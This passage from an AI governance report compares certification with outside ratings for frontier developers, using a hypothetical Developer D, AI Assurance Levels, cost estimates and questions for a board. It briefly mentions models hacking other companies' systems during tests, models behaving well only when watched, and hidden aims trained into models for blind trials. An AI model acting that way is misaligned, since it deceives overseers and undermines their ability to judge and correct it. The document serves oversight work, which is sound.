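Anthropic found its cases itself, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and Meta learned of its case from Irregular. If a certification body investigated afterwards, it did not have to tell the public. Schellman, Anthropic's certification body, would have given a customer who asked about the certificate the same answer whether it had investigated and was satisfied or had done nothing. Public authorities have been more visible. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its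 documents, and other investigations and a lawsuit followed.

### Why nobody can yet say which model works better

Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks, take part in voluntary agreements and hold certificates, so nobody can tell which of these caused any improvement in their conduct or failed to prevent any decline. There is also no good comparison group, because there are few frontier developers, and those without certificates differ from the rest in size, country and model capabilities.

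Comparing a company with its earlier self would not help much either. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, and its models have since become far better at hacking. A 2024 model unable to break into another company's systems would have caused no incident, even in a badly sealed test environment. The rise in incidents therefore doesn't show that certification made Anthropic careless.

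Counting incidents could also penalise careful companies, as it can with security breaches. For example, Anthropic found its first three cases only because it looked for them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose frameworks scored highest, both had incidents, but they may run more of these tests than most other developers and be more willing to disclose what goes wrong.

The available evidence also comes mostly from the companies. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where assessors depend heavily on information from the developer. They point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

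Researchers may eventually be able to study the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 among the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, much as they have studied certification's effect on workplace injuries. Finding a benefit among these businesses would be encouraging, but it would not show that certification stops a frontier developer from giving its staff an untested model.

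## Choosing and combining the two models for an AI developer

Although nobody can yet say which model works better overall, a scheme does not need one answer for a whole company. It can choose separately for each safety practice. D could hold a certificate for guarding its models against theft and accept a rating, with no pass mark, for the quality of its tests. Five questions help with each choice:

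1. Do people know good practice well enough to write it down? If competent assessors would write different requirements, a pass or fail depends on which assessor D hired.
2. Can an outsider observe failure? If not, an auditor can check only D's paperwork.
3. How fast does the practice change? Yearly audits suit a practice that stays much the same from one visit to the next.
4. Who relies on the result? A customer comparing fifty suppliers wants a yes or no, while a board or regulator has time to read the reasons.
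5. Who can impose a cost on D? The loss of a certificate hurts only if contracts or laws require it.

A scheme should certify a practice only if someone can write down the requirement and detect a breach of it. How long a result should stay valid depends on the speed of change. Who should receive the result, and in how much detail, depends on who relies on it and what power they have over the developer.

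The existence of a standard does not prove that people know good practice. Ziosi and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses narrow AI systems. They also warn that an area with few recognised open problems may simply be unexplored.

### Four of Developer D's practices

| | Protecting model weights | Reporting incidents | Hacking test before internal use | Judging a model's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
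| **Good practice known?** | Against most thieves, but not against states | Mostly | The order of events, but not the test | No |
| **Failure visible?** | Weak defences are, a quiet theft may not be | Late reports are, missing ones rarely | Yes, from logs and repeat tests | Often only after harm |
| **Speed of change** | Moderate | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| **Who relies on it?** | Governments, investors, the public | Victims, regulators, other developers | Staff, regulators, the public | Everyone, including D |
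| **Who can impose a cost?** | Customers, insurers | Regulators | D's board, and regulators if the promise is in a legal framework | Mainly D's board |
| **Choice** | Certificate, plus attempted break-ins | Certificate | Certificate for the order, rating for the test | Outside assessment, no certificate |

Certification has a clear advantage in protecting model weights, because D has good reason to keep its defences secret. Raters who use public documents have found little to rate, whereas an auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect the defences. The scope must include the sites where models are trained and stored, and should also cover the computing hardware, since Brundage and colleagues warn that access to it could be a weak link. D should also pay specialists to try to steal a dummy file. For defence against states, where the strictest security may be impossible at present, a rating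 of D's progress would be less misleading than a certificate. If specialists broke into certified and uncertified developers' systems equally often, the certificate would add nothing, and D should rely on the break-in tests instead.

For incident reporting, D can set fixed requirements for what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how quickly. Unreported incidents are harder to catch, so an auditor should start from security alerts, complaints and staff messages and check which of them led to a report. The auditor could also stage a mock incident and time the response. Fixed requirements would stop being the best choice if reports fell sharply after fines began while the number of alerts stayed the same. That would suggest staff were hiding incidents, and D might learn more from a confidential system that does not punish people for reporting near misses.

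The hacking test needs both assurance models. A certification auditor can check that every test was run before staff had access, while specialists rate whether the test would detect a dangerous model. D's threshold could also become a certifiable requirement if two independent teams consistently put the same models on the same side of it. If the teams disagreed about 10% of models, the chance of their agreeing on 30 in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 agreements would be fairly good evidence that the test is repeatable. The models would have to score near the threshold, because any two teams can agree about a model that can barely hack.

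Auditors cannot yet verify a requirement that a model's aims be sound. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explains that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behavior outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to systems of several agents. A model may also behave well because it is being trained or watched. The developer should therefore give outside assessors deep access and let them publish their reasoning, including their disagreements, rather than rely on a certificate that would reassure many people on very little evidence.

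The choice of assurance model should change if assessors could pass a blind trial. Researchers would train hidden aims into some AI models and not others, and the assessors would have to tell them apart with few false alarms. The assessors would need to repeat this with new kinds of AI model, because a method that works only on older ones could miss hidden aims in newer ones.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

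For any of these practices, readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. They made the cost estimates below in January 2026 and call them very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; a few internal documents; some interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
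| **AAL-2, moderate** (months at least) | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** (several years) | All models in full, and any decision or process the auditor asks about, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
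| **AAL-4, very high** (continuous) | Also the chips, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose D has skipped the hacking test for three models and lets staff use them. An AAL-1 auditor who spends three weeks testing a fourth model would probably never find out. An AAL-2 auditor would compare release records with logs and repeat some of D's tests, and so could discover the skipped tests if the sample included any of the three models. An AAL-3 auditor could see every model and would miss these three only if D had tampered with the monitoring. Even then, an AAL-4 auditor should find them, because hardware checks would show computing that D had not accounted for.

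AAL-1 was already feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and both dates are uncertain.

An assurance level, like the levels in AA1000, describes how sure the auditor is, whereas a maturity score describes how good D's practice is. Unlike a certificate, an assurance level does not depend on D passing or failing. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not fit neatly on the scale of assurance levels because its auditors would examine D's records and procedures more widely than an AAL-1 auditor would, but would not test a model, which an AAL-1 auditor does.

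Some developers now offer access that goes beyond AAL-1. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and question staff directly. Such access is not enough for AAL-2, which also requires the auditor to spend months gathering evidence and to repeat some of the developer's tests. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit, so Accenture's work could not reach that level while Anthropic pays for it.

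### Starting with principles and certifying later

For practices that are still developing, D can begin with principles and outside assessment, and add a certificate once good practice settles. The UK government has chosen a similar order for the assessors themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

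- Certify or register the individuals who do the work.
- Certify the processes they use, such as an audit for bias.
- Accredit the firms that employ them.

The government chose to start with individuals. A consortium was to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need from their clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps for auditors first. The government thought that setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature.

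Its reasons for not starting with processes apply to developers too. Technical standards are still emerging, so a certificate could imply a consensus that does not exist. The certificate would also make assessors slower to change their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. If D deploys 60 models a year, it would deploy 30 to 60 during one such approval.

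The government also thought accreditation could not achieve much soon because there were too few suitable standards. It made a partial exception for management systems, where UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001.

The British plan puts the work in a sensible order, but it imposes no duty on D. It also relies on better-qualified assessors, and the evidence from Gujarat and the factory audits gives only modest support for relying on qualifications.

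California has also started with the auditors. Mondaq reports that the governor has since asked officials to consider further steps, such as placing state-approved auditors inside frontier developers.

The main objection to certifying early is that it locks in weak practices. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that pressuring developers too early to follow even voluntary standards could obstruct progress. BSA, a software trade association, opposed California's audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

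Waiting also has drawbacks. Karnofsky accepts that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks, and he wants companies to try rough commitments and revise them often. Critics could check how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. But frequent revision is a poor measure by itself because a revision can remove a promise, so a rater should also record whether each change made a requirement stricter or weaker.

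The objection applies to what D's hacking test covers but hardly to when D runs it, because better science is unlikely to show that D should give staff access before testing. CDEI also recommended discussing certification early so that it could develop alongside the standards it would depend on.

A staged scheme needs a date for its next decision, or the decision can be put off for years, as it was in the chemical industry. D and its assessors could agree now to decide in mid-2028 whether to certify the threshold, using the comparison of 30 models. If the teams still disagreed then, the rating would continue and the assessors would publish the reason.

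### Joining a certificate to tests of the model

D can also combine a certified management system with tests of each model. The certification auditor would check that D blocks untested models, records its results and corrects failures, while testers would examine the models. The auditor and testers need to use the same identifier for each model version, because otherwise D could show the auditor a good result for one version while its staff used another. The testers should send every report to both D and the auditor, so that the auditor also sees results D would rather not file.

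Combining the two models need not double the work. Mondaq reports that under California's SB 813, an earlier audit against ISO/IEC 42001 or a SOC 2 report can count towards the law's requirements after an analysis of what it does not cover. In D's case, the earlier audit would not cover whether a model can hack.

### Results that lapse when the model changes

A test result can become misleading within days if D trains the model further or gives it new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each result come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and how people use the model. If one of these changes materially, the result would be downgraded or flagged until somebody reviews it.

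Checks would be more frequent for things that change faster. Governance and safety culture could have a thorough review once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or an incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings.

For D, further training could automatically cancel the hacking result and close access to everyone outside the testing team. Smaller changes are harder to handle because experts disagree about how large a change should trigger a new assessment. If every adjustment cancels the result, staff will press for exceptions, but a looser rule again requires a definition of "new model". A workable rule might list the changes that always cancel the result, such as more training or the removal of a safeguard, and let the assessor decide about the rest.

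### Costs and the supply of assessors

D could not afford to have outsiders audit all 60 models separately, which would cost $18 million a year at the lowest estimate for AAL-1. It could instead run automated tests on all of them and send outside auditors the few whose scores jump or come close to the threshold, along with some models that D did not choose.

A management certificate is much cheaper. D's first audit and two surveillance visits would take about 64 auditor-days over three years. At an assumed $2,000 a day, they would cost $128,000, less than half the lowest estimate for one AAL-1 audit. D's staff would also spend time preparing, and the fee would not cover tests of its models.

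For the largest developers, assurance is limited more by a shortage of people to do the work than by money. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the Accord's six signatories might cost about $6 million. The CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva reports that METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months but has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's chief executive says it has struggled to hire enough researchers even with the new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

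Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That could relieve the shortage, though much of the new capacity would belong to Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the British AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people. The UK government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, including methods for highly capable systems.

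Dividing the work also keeps the few people who understand hacking tests from spending their time comparing test dates with access logs.

### What a board committee should ask for first

A board committee that meets in January 2027, as the Accord's signatories intend, will probably have no finished audit to review. It can still set the terms of the first one, and should ask for:

1. A list of every model that staff have used since the company signed the Accord, taken from the access system, with the dates of the first test and first use. At D, this would reveal the three untested models before the audit had even begun.
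2. Every control, what management intends it to achieve, and the controls that management considered and rejected. Modest intentions are easy to satisfy.
3. The auditor's contract, including the assurance level, the sites and models in scope, and the right to speak to staff in private. It should also give a date for the report, since, as Stan noted, the Accord sets none.
4. The auditor's ties to the company, including any other business between them. More than 100 AI researchers have also called for embedded evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs and whose rewards do not depend on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If the committee accepts an exception, it should publish its reasons.
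5. The full report, straight from the auditor, with a list of everything the company refused to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions from a refusal without good reason, and the committee can do the same.
6. A public summary. California's AB 1405 offers a useful template, because it requires audit reports to cover the scope, results, limitations and remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
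7. The name of the person who can take a model away from staff, and a deadline for doing so. At D, that person could have 24 hours to close access to any untested model, and would have to tell the committee the same day if a senior manager objected.
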